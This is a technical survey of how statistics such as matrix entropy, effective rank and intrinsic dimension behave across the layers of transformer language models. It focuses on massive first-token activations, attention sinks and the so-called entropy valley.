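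The term "effective rank" can refer to two formulas. Skean and colleagues state that effective rank is at most e^H, but their proof defines effective rank using the singular values instead of their squares. With that definition, the second row has an effective rank of 3.58, which is more than its e^H of 2.56. The inequality is reversed because squaring makes large values more dominant.

The three-region view doesn't directly predict these statistics. People who think the middle layers are a bottleneck expect entropy, effective rank and participation ratio to fall there and anisotropy to rise. But the formulas measure each direction's share of the total, which can fall even while the activations along that direction grow. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026) tracked the smallest singular value of the activations in Pythia-1b. In the trained model, it was about 206 times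 as large after the last block as at the embedding, so the weakest direction had grown in absolute terms, whatever happened to its share.

Directions that account for a small share of the variance can also matter a great deal to the output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The unembedding direction of the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the directions along which the vectors varied most. Interventions showed that the models needed the thousands of low-variance directions at every step of generation. A model can therefore use more than three directions even when the effective rank is 3.

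### Outlier dimensions and heavy tails

Singular values don't depend on which coordinates describe the stream. Excess kurtosis does. For the *d* entries x_i of one vector, with average x̄ and standard deviation s, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i-\bar{x})^4}{s^4} - 3$$

Entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution have an excess kurtosis of about 0. The logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, gives 1.2. A vector with 999 entries of ±1 and one entry of 100 gives about 820. A rotation could spread that 100 evenly over all the dimensions and bring the excess kurtosis close to 0 without changing any vector's length or the matrix entropy. High kurtosis therefore means that the extreme values sit on individual dimensions.

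An outlier dimension has a far larger value than the other dimensions at most tokens, whereas a massive activation usually affects only the first token. Conjecture's post on GPT-2 described activations as nearly Gaussian with a few extreme outliers. In the smallest GPT-2, the outliers stayed in the same dimensions across tokens and layers, and according to the post, setting such values to zero sharply raises the loss. Commenters objected that the curves didn't look Gaussian. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) corrected the description, placing the distributions between Gaussian and logistic, with outliers too extreme for either.

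The later post tracked the largest absolute value in each block of Pythia models through training. These values were small in the first two blocks, reached full size by the second or third, stayed there through most of the network and shrank in the last few blocks. This is one of the clearer matches to the three-region view, and Conjecture suggests that the model removes the outliers because they would distort the final readout. However, an outlier dimension and a massive activation would look the same in these plots.

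Recent models still have dimensions that stand out. In Llama 2, Srivastava and Kanan found that about 1% of the normalisation weights depart from the shared trend. These weights multiply the stream before each block processes it, so a model can keep an extreme value in the stream while shrinking it in each block's input. Conjecture had seen signs of this in GPT-2, where many outlying normalisation weights were close to zero.

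Outlier dimensions also inflate cosine similarity. If two vectors like the one above share the entry of 100 but have unrelated entries of ±1 in the other 999 dimensions, their cosine similarity is about 0.91.

### Choices that change the curve

The choice to include or exclude the first token often affects these statistics the most. Its activation vector can be so large that it alone pulls matrix entropy almost to zero, and it also distorts the mean norm and CKA. Reporting each statistic with and without the first token would show how much of a layer-by-layer curve is due to that token.

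Centring means subtracting the average token vector before computing singular values. Consider four tokens with the vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). Without centring, the shared 10 holds 99% of the squared length, so the effective rank is 1.06. Centring removes the shared 10 and leaves the two directions in which the tokens differ, so the effective rank is 2. Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compute matrix entropy without centring. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) defines spectral entropy for the residual stream with centring, so its values aren't comparable with theirs. Centring removes an outlier dimension that has the same value at every token, but not a single token with a huge vector, which remains far from the average.

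Some researchers first rescale every vector to length 1 so that each token counts equally. This suits questions about the information available to the next block, although that block also applies its normalisation weights. If the software returns the last layer's vectors after the final normalisation and the other layers' vectors without it, the mean norm will seem to change abruptly at the last layer because of the normalisation, not the layer itself.

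Depending on which tokens are pooled, an activation statistic can describe differences within a prompt, between prompts, or both. Suppose all the tokens of one prompt lie along a horizontal axis and all those of another along a vertical axis. The effective rank is 1 within each prompt and can reach 2 for the pooled tokens. Skean and colleagues distinguish "prompt entropy", calculated over the tokens of one prompt, from "dataset entropy", calculated across prompts after averaging each prompt's tokens into one vector. A layer could give all the tokens in a prompt nearly the same vector and still keep different prompts far apart, so low prompt entropy would be a poor sign that the layer had lost information about the prompt. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) pools the tokens of 100 prompts and measures only the last layer, so its effective rank can't describe a trend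 over depth.

These statistics also depend on the input text. When Skean and colleagues replaced tokens in Pythia-410M's input with repeats from the same passage, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers. Replacing tokens with random ones raised entropy, mostly in the first few layers. Guda found that the number of effective dimensions near the prediction depended on how much the prompts required the model to distinguish. It was below 20 for prompts with one-word answers.

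A small sample puts a ceiling on every count of directions. A 50-token prompt can't have an effective rank above 50, even in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens raises the maximum entropy from 4.6 to 6.9 nats. Dividing by the maximum helps but doesn't remove the problem. For *n* independent vectors spread equally over all *d* dimensions, the expected participation ratio is roughly

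$$\frac{d}{1+d/n}$$

so 4,096 tokens in 4,096 dimensions would give about 2,048, half the true value. Comparisons between layers are safe from this only if every layer uses the same tokens, and comparisons between models also need similar widths.

The result also depends on where in the layer researchers record activations. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) measured spectral entropy and participation ratio inside MLP blocks. In GPT-2, both rose when the activations passed through the nonlinear function. Skean and colleagues measured entropy after each step of a layer. They found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, but a marked drop in entropy after the model added those outputs to the residual stream. The results are compatible, because a block can add varied vectors to a stream that a few directions dominate.

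### Different quantities called "entropy"

An entropy summarises a set of probabilities, and studies of layers take those probabilities from quite different places.

| Where the term appears | What the probabilities are | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues; Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Shares of squared length along each direction | A few directions dominate |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, "mixing score" | One position's attention weights | The head attends to few tokens |
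| *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* | Next-token probabilities | The model is confident |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Shares of activation values in each bin of a histogram | Most values fall in a few bins |

The histogram version is the easiest to confuse with matrix entropy, because both use the activations of one layer and both have been used as evidence of a bottleneck. But one can be high when the other is low. If every token has the same vector, with 1,000 widely spread entries, matrix entropy is zero and histogram entropy is high. If every token has a 1 in its own dimension and zeros elsewhere, matrix entropy is at its maximum, but histogram entropy is low because almost all the values fall in the bin for zero.

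Sahoo and colleagues report a histogram entropy of 0.089 bits when Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers directly and 0.084 when it writes out its reasoning. If only two bins were in use, 0.089 bits would mean one held about 99% of the values. A few extreme activations can cause this when the bins span the full range, so the low entropies don't show that the layer stores little information.

They define a bottleneck as any layer in the lowest quarter of a model's layer entropies, so a 28-layer model will have about seven bottleneck layers even if its entropies barely differ. Similarly, they define "reasoning hops" as the layers in the top quarter by change in norm. They found exactly seven hops both with and without written reasoning and took this as a sign of similar computation, but the definition nearly guarantees the same count.

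### Why untrained networks are a needed baseline

A curve can have a striking shape before the model has learned anything. Suppose each layer adds a random vector, perpendicular to the stream and as long as the original embedding. After ℓ layers the stream is √(ℓ+1) times its starting length, and the similarity between one layer and the next is

$$\cos\!\left(h^{\ell},\,h^{\ell+1}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{\ell+1}{\ell+2}}$$

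The similarity passes 0.94 at the eighth layer and keeps rising. Shao and colleagues' rule would therefore count every layer from the eighth onward as idle, even though the earlier layers in this network do equally meaningless work. The drop in similarity that Shao and colleagues found in the last layers is more informative, because random additions of constant length would not produce it.

Pythia's developers released weights from many points in training, which makes it easy to compare layer statistics over time. *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* reports that after a single training step, the smallest singular value in Pythia-1b was already about 12 times larger at the last block than at the embedding. This ratio rose to 299 by step 50,000, then settled at 206. So some of the growth across layers comes from the architecture and starting weights, but most comes from training.

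Other patterns are absent at the start of training. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran one maths problem through Pythia checkpoints and found that the fall in matrix entropy appeared only around step 1,000. Conjecture found that residual-stream activations began close to Gaussian and developed heavy tails within the first few thousand steps. Both patterns must therefore come from training rather than from the additive design alone.

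Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* how misleading a measurement can be without a random-weight network for comparison. They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, features from random-weight networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones on standard measures of interpretability. One measure did separate them, because features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models but remained tied to one or a few in random models.

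The choice of random network also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues used both Pythia's starting weights and a version in which they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second version was closer to the trained model on several measures, especially the size of the activations in larger models. They suggest this is because training changes the overall scale of the weights. A researcher who studied norm growth using only the starting weights as a baseline could mistake this change of scale for learned structure.

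## The entropy valley and the massive activations behind it

The main statistical evidence for a bottleneck in the middle layers comes from matrix entropy, which is low when a few directions hold most of the token vectors' squared length. In many decoder-only models, matrix entropy falls in the early layers, stays low through the middle and recovers near the end, forming the entropy valley.

Skean and colleagues described the valley in February 2025. They calculated prompt entropy, the matrix entropy of the tokens within one prompt, on Wikipedia text for three kinds of model. Pythia-410M had a deep valley, while BERT's entropy stayed high at every depth. Mamba, which processes text with a recurrent update instead of attention, also had a flatter curve than Pythia. Among Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, larger ones had deeper valleys. During training, entropy in the middle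 layers kept falling, while the earliest layers changed little after an initial period.

Skean and colleagues then looked at image models. AIM, an autoregressive model that predicts each patch of an image from the patches before it, also had a valley. Four vision transformers with other training objectives changed more steadily with depth. The researchers concluded that autoregressive training "induces an information bottleneck mid-depth". In their account, BERT processes the whole input at once and has little need to discard anything, whereas a left-to-right model filters out non-local detail in its middle layers and later expands what remains.

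Their theoretical support for this reading is an inequality:

$$\log N - \text{InfoNCE} \;\le\; I(X;Z) \;\le\; H(Z)$$

InfoNCE is a loss that is low when altered copies of one text get similar vectors and different texts get different ones, and N is the number of texts. H(Z) is Shannon entropy, which is only "analogous" to matrix entropy in the proof's wording, so low matrix entropy doesn't prove that the layer holds little information about its input. Suppose four equally likely texts get vectors that are 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the same vector. The Shannon entropy is 2 bits because all four are different, but the matrix entropy is zero because they share one direction. The inequality also concerns entropy across texts, whereas the valley is in the entropy within one text.

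### One token with an enormous vector

In October 2025, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced the valley to massive activations at a single token. Massive activations are extremely large values in the residual stream, usually at the first token and in a few dimensions. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports values of around 3,000 in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, with three affected dimensions in each.

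Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. The first token has nothing before it, so every head attends only to that token, and the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map. In the early layers, this map turns almost any token's vector toward one particular direction s. One or two early MLP blocks respond very strongly to that direction. These blocks multiply two projections of the same normalised input h, so in a few dimensions the output is roughly

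$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

with a very large λ. When Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, more than 98% of items produced a massive activation in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and newlines can set off the same process at later positions.

Because each layer adds to the stream, the large values persist until one or more late blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the 31st. The resulting vector is nearly the same for every prompt. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the very long vectors in a given model point in the same direction, regardless of text, layer or position.

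Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that draws much of a head's attention although it carries little content. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't simply attend to nothing. It can, however, put most of its weight on a token whose projected vector is close to zero, and then it adds almost nothing to the stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues score token *k* as a sink by the average weight it receives from all T positions:

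$$\text{sink score}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\alpha_{tk}$$

A layer's sink rate is the share of its heads in which this score is at least 0.3.

### Why a long vector lowers matrix entropy

Let X be the matrix of token vectors at one layer, with x_0 for the first token. The squared largest singular value, σ_1², is the most squared length that any single direction can hold, so the amount held by any particular direction is a lower bound on it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues choose the direction of x_0 itself:

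$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert Xx_0\rVert^2}{\lVert x_0\rVert^2} \;=\; \lVert x_0\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

Here θ_i is the angle between token *i*'s vector and the first token's. Write M for the squared norm of the first token and R for the summed squared norms of the rest. The alignment α is the share of R that lies along x_0, between 0 and 1. The result is then

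$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The total squared length is M + R. With c = M/R, the largest direction therefore holds a share of at least

$$p = \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}$$

For a given largest share, entropy is highest when the remainder spreads evenly over the other directions. If X has rank r and p is at least 1/r, this gives

$$H \;\le\; -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)+(1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

If M/R = 1000, α = 0 and the rank is 100, then p is 1000/1001 and the three terms are about 0.0010, 0.0069 and 0.0046. Matrix entropy is therefore at most about 0.012 nats, compared with 4.6 nats for 100 equal directions.

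If the text has 100 tokens and the other 99 vectors are equally long, M/R = 1000 means the first vector is about 315 times as long as each of them. R is a sum over the other tokens, so a text ten times as long would have an M/R of about 100 with the same first token. The depth of the valley therefore depends partly on prompt length.

### How much of the valley the first token explains

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the first token's norm, matrix entropy and sink rate at every layer of six models: two sizes of Pythia, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. On maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's norm rose sharply, and sink rates rose to nearly 1. Within each model, this happened at the same layer whatever the prompt, such as layer 5 in Pythia-410M. Code, web text and other maths problems gave similar curves, as did single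 prompts in three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

To quantify the match, they correlated the changes in each measure from one layer to the next. Changes in norm and changes in entropy had a correlation of −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models. LLaMA3 8B was an outlier because its first token already has a huge norm in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to correlate. The correlation between norm and sink rate, measured one layer later, was weaker, at 0.58.

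The −0.9 doesn't independently confirm the theorem. Matrix entropy is calculated from the same vectors, including the first one, so a jump in that vector's length has to lower it. Comparing the bound with the measured entropy is more informative. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the two were almost equal, so the first token's length accounts for nearly all of the valley there, and other tokens turning toward it contribute little.

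They also removed the massive activation from LLaMA3 8B as it ran, by deleting only the first MLP block's addition to the first token. The first token's norm then stayed no more than twice that of the other tokens. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and the sink rate fell from at least 0.85 to zero. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up over several layers, and removing one stage removed only part of the compression.

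The size of the remaining entropy is hard to interpret because the paper gives these values in bits, but its main plots show normalised entropy, a fraction of the maximum. If 0.5 is in bits, the effective rank of the altered model is about 1.4, and one direction still dominates. If 0.5 means half the maximum, the effective rank is 10 for a 100-token text.

Massive activations are less closely linked to attention sinks than to entropy. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention cases in which sinks survived after the compression was gone. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* reports that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. It also reports that the causal effect on sinks of clamping the affected dimensions differed between architectures.

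Massive activations also suggest another explanation for the differences that Skean and colleagues found between models. In a left-to-right transformer, the first position is the only one that never receives information from another token, which makes its vector so predictable. BERT has no such position, and Mamba has no attention heads, so it doesn't need an attention sink. AIM, however, does predict image patches in order. The differences may therefore reflect how each model treats the first item, without any general pressure to discard information. Nobody seems to have tested this in the image models.

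### Mix, compress and refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose three phases, with boundaries at about 20% and 85% of the model's depth. These phases follow the rise and fall of the first token's norm.

In the first phase, heads spread their attention widely and mix information between tokens. The evidence is the "mixing score", which is the average entropy of the attention weights. It starts at around 0.7 and falls to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appear.

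In the second phase, sinks hold back further mixing and matrix entropy is low. How strongly the heads use the sink depends on the prompt. Mixing in the early layers was almost identical for web texts that produced strong sinks and those that produced weak ones. The difference was concentrated in the middle and later layers.

The third phase begins when the token norms become more equal. The ratio of the first token's norm to the others' falls from more than 1,000 to less than ten, mostly because the other norms grow. Many heads then attend sharply to the current token or the previous one. Bloom, the only one of the six models without rotary position encoding, returns to broad mixing instead.

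The boundaries vary widely, and the mixing phase lasts for only one layer in some models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the massive activation lasts from about 6% to 97% of the depth, leaving very little of it for the first and last phases. The boundaries are also based on changes in one unusual vector, so they match the three-region view only if the processing of ordinary tokens changes at the same depths. The mixing scores suggest that it does at the first boundary.

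Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conjecture that massive activations develop in the middle layers because these are free of the pressures on the early and late layers. Their ablation doesn't test this, because it shows what the massive activation causes, not why training produced it. Some of Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the output does exert pressure on these features. When they calculated the training loss only at positions after the first 1,024, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46% to 13%, so the model's use of sinks depends on which predictions it is trained to make.

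### Low entropy without lost information

Four tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a matrix entropy of 1.386 nats. If the first vector becomes 100 times as long, the entropy drops to about 0.003, even though the other three vectors haven't changed and the normalisation before the next block removes the first one's extra length.

A long first vector also hides whatever the other tokens are doing. If it is perpendicular to the rest, the entropy splits into two parts:

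$$H = \big[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big] + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

H_rest is the matrix entropy of the other tokens on their own. In the earlier case, with M/R = 1000, the first part is 0.0079 nats. If the other 99 tokens all pointed the same way, H_rest would be zero and the total would be 0.0079. If they were perpendicular and equally long, H_rest would be 4.6 and the total would be 0.0125. These totals would look the same on a plot with a scale from 0 to 4.6, so the valley doesn't show whether the other tokens are severely compressed or not compressed at all.

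The dominant direction also contains almost no information about the text. In many models, every prompt starts with the same beginning-of-sequence token, so the first token's vector is identical for all texts. In these models, low matrix entropy in the middle layers mostly reflects this large, constant vector.

The smaller directions don't vanish either. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) found that one singular value is usually much larger than the others, but the matrices kept full rank and the smallest singular values stayed well above zero.

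### What remains without the long vector

Nobody seems to have published the entropy curve of an unaltered model with the first token left out, although the calculation would take little compute. The LLaMA3 8B ablation is only a partial substitute, because removing the sinks changes what many heads do to all the other tokens.

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, comes closer by rescaling every token's vector to the same length before measuring. Wang measured two layers of the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B on about 31,000 tokens from 256 texts, and calculated effective rank from the squared singular values and a second version, RankMe, from the unsquared ones.

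| Statistic | Layer 14 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, original lengths | 1.06 | 193 |
| Effective rank, equal lengths | 309 | 192 |
| RankMe, original lengths | 120 | 771 |
| RankMe, equal lengths | 718 | 765 |

At layer 14, one direction holds 99.5% of the variance when the vectors keep their original lengths, but 5.8% when they are rescaled to equal length. After rescaling, the middle layer has a higher effective rank than the last layer, though its RankMe is still lower by about 6%. Rescaling hardly changes the last layer's values because Wang took its vectors after the model's final normalisation, which had already made their lengths similar.

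In this model, then, almost all of the difference between the two layers comes from vector length. But Wang pooled tokens from all the texts, so the vectors within each text could still be more alike at layer 14 than at the final layer. The result also comes from one small model.

### The case that the compression has a function

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think the valley is more than an artefact of the measurement. They argue that the massive activation is useful because it creates sinks, which stop tokens from mixing so much that their vectors all become alike. They also propose that the middle layers keep high-level context in a few dominant directions and discard redundant detail, which the late layers then restore as token-specific information. As evidence, they cite the finding that middle layers perform strongly on classification and other embedding tasks, whereas next-token prediction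 keeps improving up to the last layer.

The argument about mixing is plausible, but it is about sinks, which don't require low matrix entropy. Sun and colleagues separated the two by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. They measured perplexity, for which lower values mean better predictions, the share of heads with sinks and the largest activation:

| Training variant | Perplexity | Sinks | Largest activation |
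|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention outputs gated according to the current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss only after the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third variants keep their sinks with much smaller activations. The last has few sinks, but its activations are ten times as large as the standard model's. None of these models predicts text noticeably worse than the standard one. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as "implicit parameters", supplying a constant that the model can use in any prompt, and that a model trained without them does the same job in other ways. They didn't report matrix entropy for these models, so it isn't certain that the valley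 disappears along with the massive activations.

The idea that the dominant directions preserve context fits poorly with the theorem in the same paper, because the dominant direction in the middle layers is the first token's, and that token has no context to preserve. The embedding results don't closely match the valley either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the best embeddings came after the lowest-entropy layers, once entropy had begun to rise. And in *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), a model with narrower middle layers avoided the entropy collapse that occurred in a constant-width model.

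### Token covariance maps

In November 2026, Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, reported a similar valley using a different object. A token covariance map is a table with one row and one column for each token in a prompt, showing how similarly each pair of token vectors departs from the average. With H for the T × d matrix of token vectors at one layer and H̃ for the same matrix after subtracting the average vector, the map is

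$$C = \frac{1}{d}\,\tilde{H}\tilde{H}^{\top}$$

The map's rows and columns are positions in the prompt, so a researcher can see which parts belong to the question and which to each answer option. The map's effective rank summarises it in one number.

Eliasof studied 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, covering almost 20,000 combinations of prompt and model. Effective rank started high, fell to a minimum and rose again toward the end. Patterns linking the question to the options, and the options to one another, became visible late in the network. Eliasof calls this "compress-then-compare" and distinguishes a geometric bottleneck, meaning a minimum in effective rank, from an information bottleneck.

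The position of the minimum hardly depended on the prompt's content. It stayed at the same layer when Eliasof reworded the instructions, reordered the options or replaced an option with an irrelevant one. Asking the model to inspect the options instead of choosing one made almost no difference. In Pythia-410M, the curve was nearly flat before training.

A massive first token would produce the same stability. In Qwen2.5-7B, the minimum was at a relative depth of about 0.11, the fourth of 28 layers, which is also where Sun and colleagues found that the model's massive activation first appears. The match is approximate because Eliasof sampled nine depths for this comparison, and the neighbouring ones were several layers away.

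Eliasof checked whether vector length was responsible for the valley by rescaling the vectors. The minimum fell between the first and last measured depths for 99.97% of prompts with the standard map and for 91.3% after rescaling. But Eliasof subtracted the average before rescaling, and a massive first token distorts the average, so the second result may not be evidence that a valley remains once length no longer matters.

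In a hypothetical example, 100 tokens have vectors that are all perpendicular to one another, the first of length 10,000 and the other 99 of length 10. The average vector has a component of 100 along the first token's direction. Subtracting this average gives each of the other tokens a component of −100 in that direction, ten times its original length. Rescaling then makes these 99 vectors almost identical, and the effective rank is about 1.1. If the vectors were rescaled first, as in Wang's measurements, the effective rank would be close to 99. The 91.3% figure therefore can't show that the ordinary tokens are compressed.

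The same distortion could explain part of the late expansion. While the first token's activation is massive, the subtraction adds the same large component to every other token, so they all seem to vary together. When a late block cancels the massive activation, differences between the options become visible in the map, even if they were in the vectors all along.

In one test of what the model can still use at the minimum, Eliasof projected the vectors near it onto the strongest quarter of the map's directions and discarded the rest. Accuracy in choosing an answer label fell by about 7 percentage points. If the strongest directions held everything the model needed, the drop should have been close to zero. But random noise of the same size did similar damage to the later patterns between options, so the experiment doesn't show that the discarded directions were special.

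A second experiment bears more directly on the bottleneck claim. Eliasof took two prompts of equal token length that differed in a single answer option. At the layer with the lowest effective rank, he copied the vectors for the replacement option into the run on the original prompt and left every other position unchanged. He then measured the probability the model assigned to the full text of each option. The replacement became the model's top choice in about 10% of cases where it hadn't been before. Its score relative to the best original option rose by 3.7 units of average log-probability, and vectors from an unrelated option had far less effect.

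The copied vectors must therefore have carried information about what the replacement option said, even at the depth where the effective rank of the whole prompt was lowest, and later layers used that information. Some details of the option may have been lost, but the result rules out the strongest reading of the valley, in which the middle layers reduce a prompt to a few directions and keep nothing else.

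## Which layers give the most useful representations

Eliasof's patching experiment didn't test how usable the surviving information is at the depth with the lowest effective rank. If the middle layers discard detail, their vectors should be simple and of limited use, but if they hold a rich description of the text that isn't yet in the output format, their vectors should suit many tasks better than the last layer's. Researchers have tested these predictions by estimating how many coordinates the vectors need at each depth, and by using each layer's vectors to classify and compare texts.

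### Counting coordinates on a curved surface

The activations that one layer of a language model produces for different texts are vectors that lie on a surface, which may be curved. The intrinsic dimension of that surface is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a small region of it. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when rolled up, because two numbers still specify any position on it.

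Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, works as follows:

1. Collect one vector from the same layer for each of several thousand texts.
2. For each vector, measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.
3. Divide them to get the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
4. Find the dimension *d* that best fits all the ratios.

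If the points are about equally dense around each location, the number of points within a radius r grows in proportion to r to the power *d*. The chance that the ratio exceeds some value x is then

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. In ten dimensions, only one point in 1,024 does. A ratio of these distances close to 1 therefore indicates many dimensions. To estimate the number of dimensions, *d*, *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where μ is the ratio and F is the share of points with a ratio of μ or less. The plot should be a straight line with slope *d*.

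The closest neighbours may differ only by noise, so a later estimator, GRIDE, compares the distances to the *k*-th and 2*k*-th neighbours instead. Researchers can then check whether the estimate is stable as *k* grows. If *k* is too large, the curvature of the surface distorts the result.

### A peak where one might expect compression

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) mainly studied transformers for proteins and images. The protein models, ESM-2, fill in masked amino acids, and the image models, iGPT, predict the next pixel. They averaged each sequence's vectors into one and applied TwoNN.

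In ESM-2, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at 20 to 32 depending on model size. It then fell to between 5 and 7 and rose again near the end. In iGPT, it peaked at 25 to 32 and then fell. In the two larger iGPT models, it reached a minimum of about 22 around 40% of the way through the network, then rose to a second, shallower peak.

The most useful vectors came after the first peak in intrinsic dimension, where the dimension was low. Valeriani and colleagues measured how often a vector's nearest neighbours shared its label. For distantly related proteins, this overlap was about 0.8 in the low-dimension region and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images, it was highest around 40% of the way through the network. Their evidence on language was preliminary. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, intrinsic dimension had three peaks, and neighbours shared a sentiment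 label most often at the first minimum between peaks.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) tested OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream. (The lead author is not the Cheng of the Engram study.) They drew five sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 words long, from each of three text collections (books, Wikipedia and a general training corpus). They then applied GRIDE to the vector at the last token of each sequence.

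Intrinsic dimension was in the tens at every layer. In four of the models, it began to peak at layer 6 or 7 and the peak was mostly over by layer 20, or from roughly 20% to 60% of the model's depth. In OPT, the peak ran from layer 17 to layer 23. In Pythia and Llama 3, the peak was at depths where the entropy valley might lead one to expect simple vectors. All five models also had a second peak near the end, which was smaller than the first except in OLMo.

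The peak in intrinsic dimension depends on both training and meaningful text. It was missing in untrained Pythia and grew during training. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, intrinsic dimension stayed low at every layer.

Other researchers have found similar profiles. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers for 100-word Wikipedia passages, with a second peak in the late layers of OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports maximum intrinsic dimensions of 19 to 22 in six smaller models, or 1% to 3% of the width of their residual streams.

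### What the peak layers are good for

Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Two tasks involved surface features of the text, namely a sentence's length and whether it contains a particular word. Accuracy on both dropped through the peak, although word detection improved again afterwards. Three other tasks were to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, whether it makes sense, and whether it describes two events in a plausible order. Accuracy on these was generally at or near its maximum within the peak. In OPT, both the peak and the improvement came in later layers.

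Accuracy in classifying film reviews by sentiment and online comments by toxicity also levelled off during the peak and stayed high afterwards. This information therefore first becomes easy to read during the peak, and later layers are about as useful.

Texts that were close together in one model's peak layers also tended to be close together in another's. Models whose peak started earlier predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the starting layer and the prediction error. That correlation comes from 15 points from only five models, so it is weak evidence that an early peak helps.

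Valeriani and colleagues find meaning clearest after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues find that it first appears within the peak. Cheng's team suggests that the results differ partly because it used last-token vectors and trained classifiers, whereas the earlier team used averages and nearest neighbours.

A nearest-neighbour test favours layers with low intrinsic dimension, even if other layers make the relevant information equally available. Suppose positive and negative reviews differ by 2 along one coordinate, and 20 other coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The difference in sentiment adds 4 to the squared distance between a positive and a negative review, while the other coordinates add 40 on average. A review's nearest neighbour will often have the opposite sentiment, but a trained classifier can ignore the other 20 coordinates and separate the reviews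 perfectly.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) also reports that a language model's vectors for image captions best predicted human brain responses in the layers after the phase of high intrinsic dimension.

### How both measurements can be right

Matrix entropy depends on how the variance divides among directions, and intrinsic dimension depends on how many ways a point can move while staying on the surface. Locating a point on a slightly bent ruler, 30 cm long and 3 cm wide, takes two coordinates, but the ruler's length accounts for about 99% of the variance in the points' positions.

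The same can happen with many more dimensions. Suppose a gently curved surface has one long direction with a standard deviation of 100 and 19 short ones with a standard deviation of 1 each. The long direction holds 99.8% of the variance, so the effective rank is about 1.02, but the intrinsic dimension is 20.

The opposite can also happen. The points

$$(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t,\ \dots,\ \cos 10t,\ \sin 10t)$$

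lie on a closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But the curve winds equally through 20 directions, which gives an effective rank of 20.

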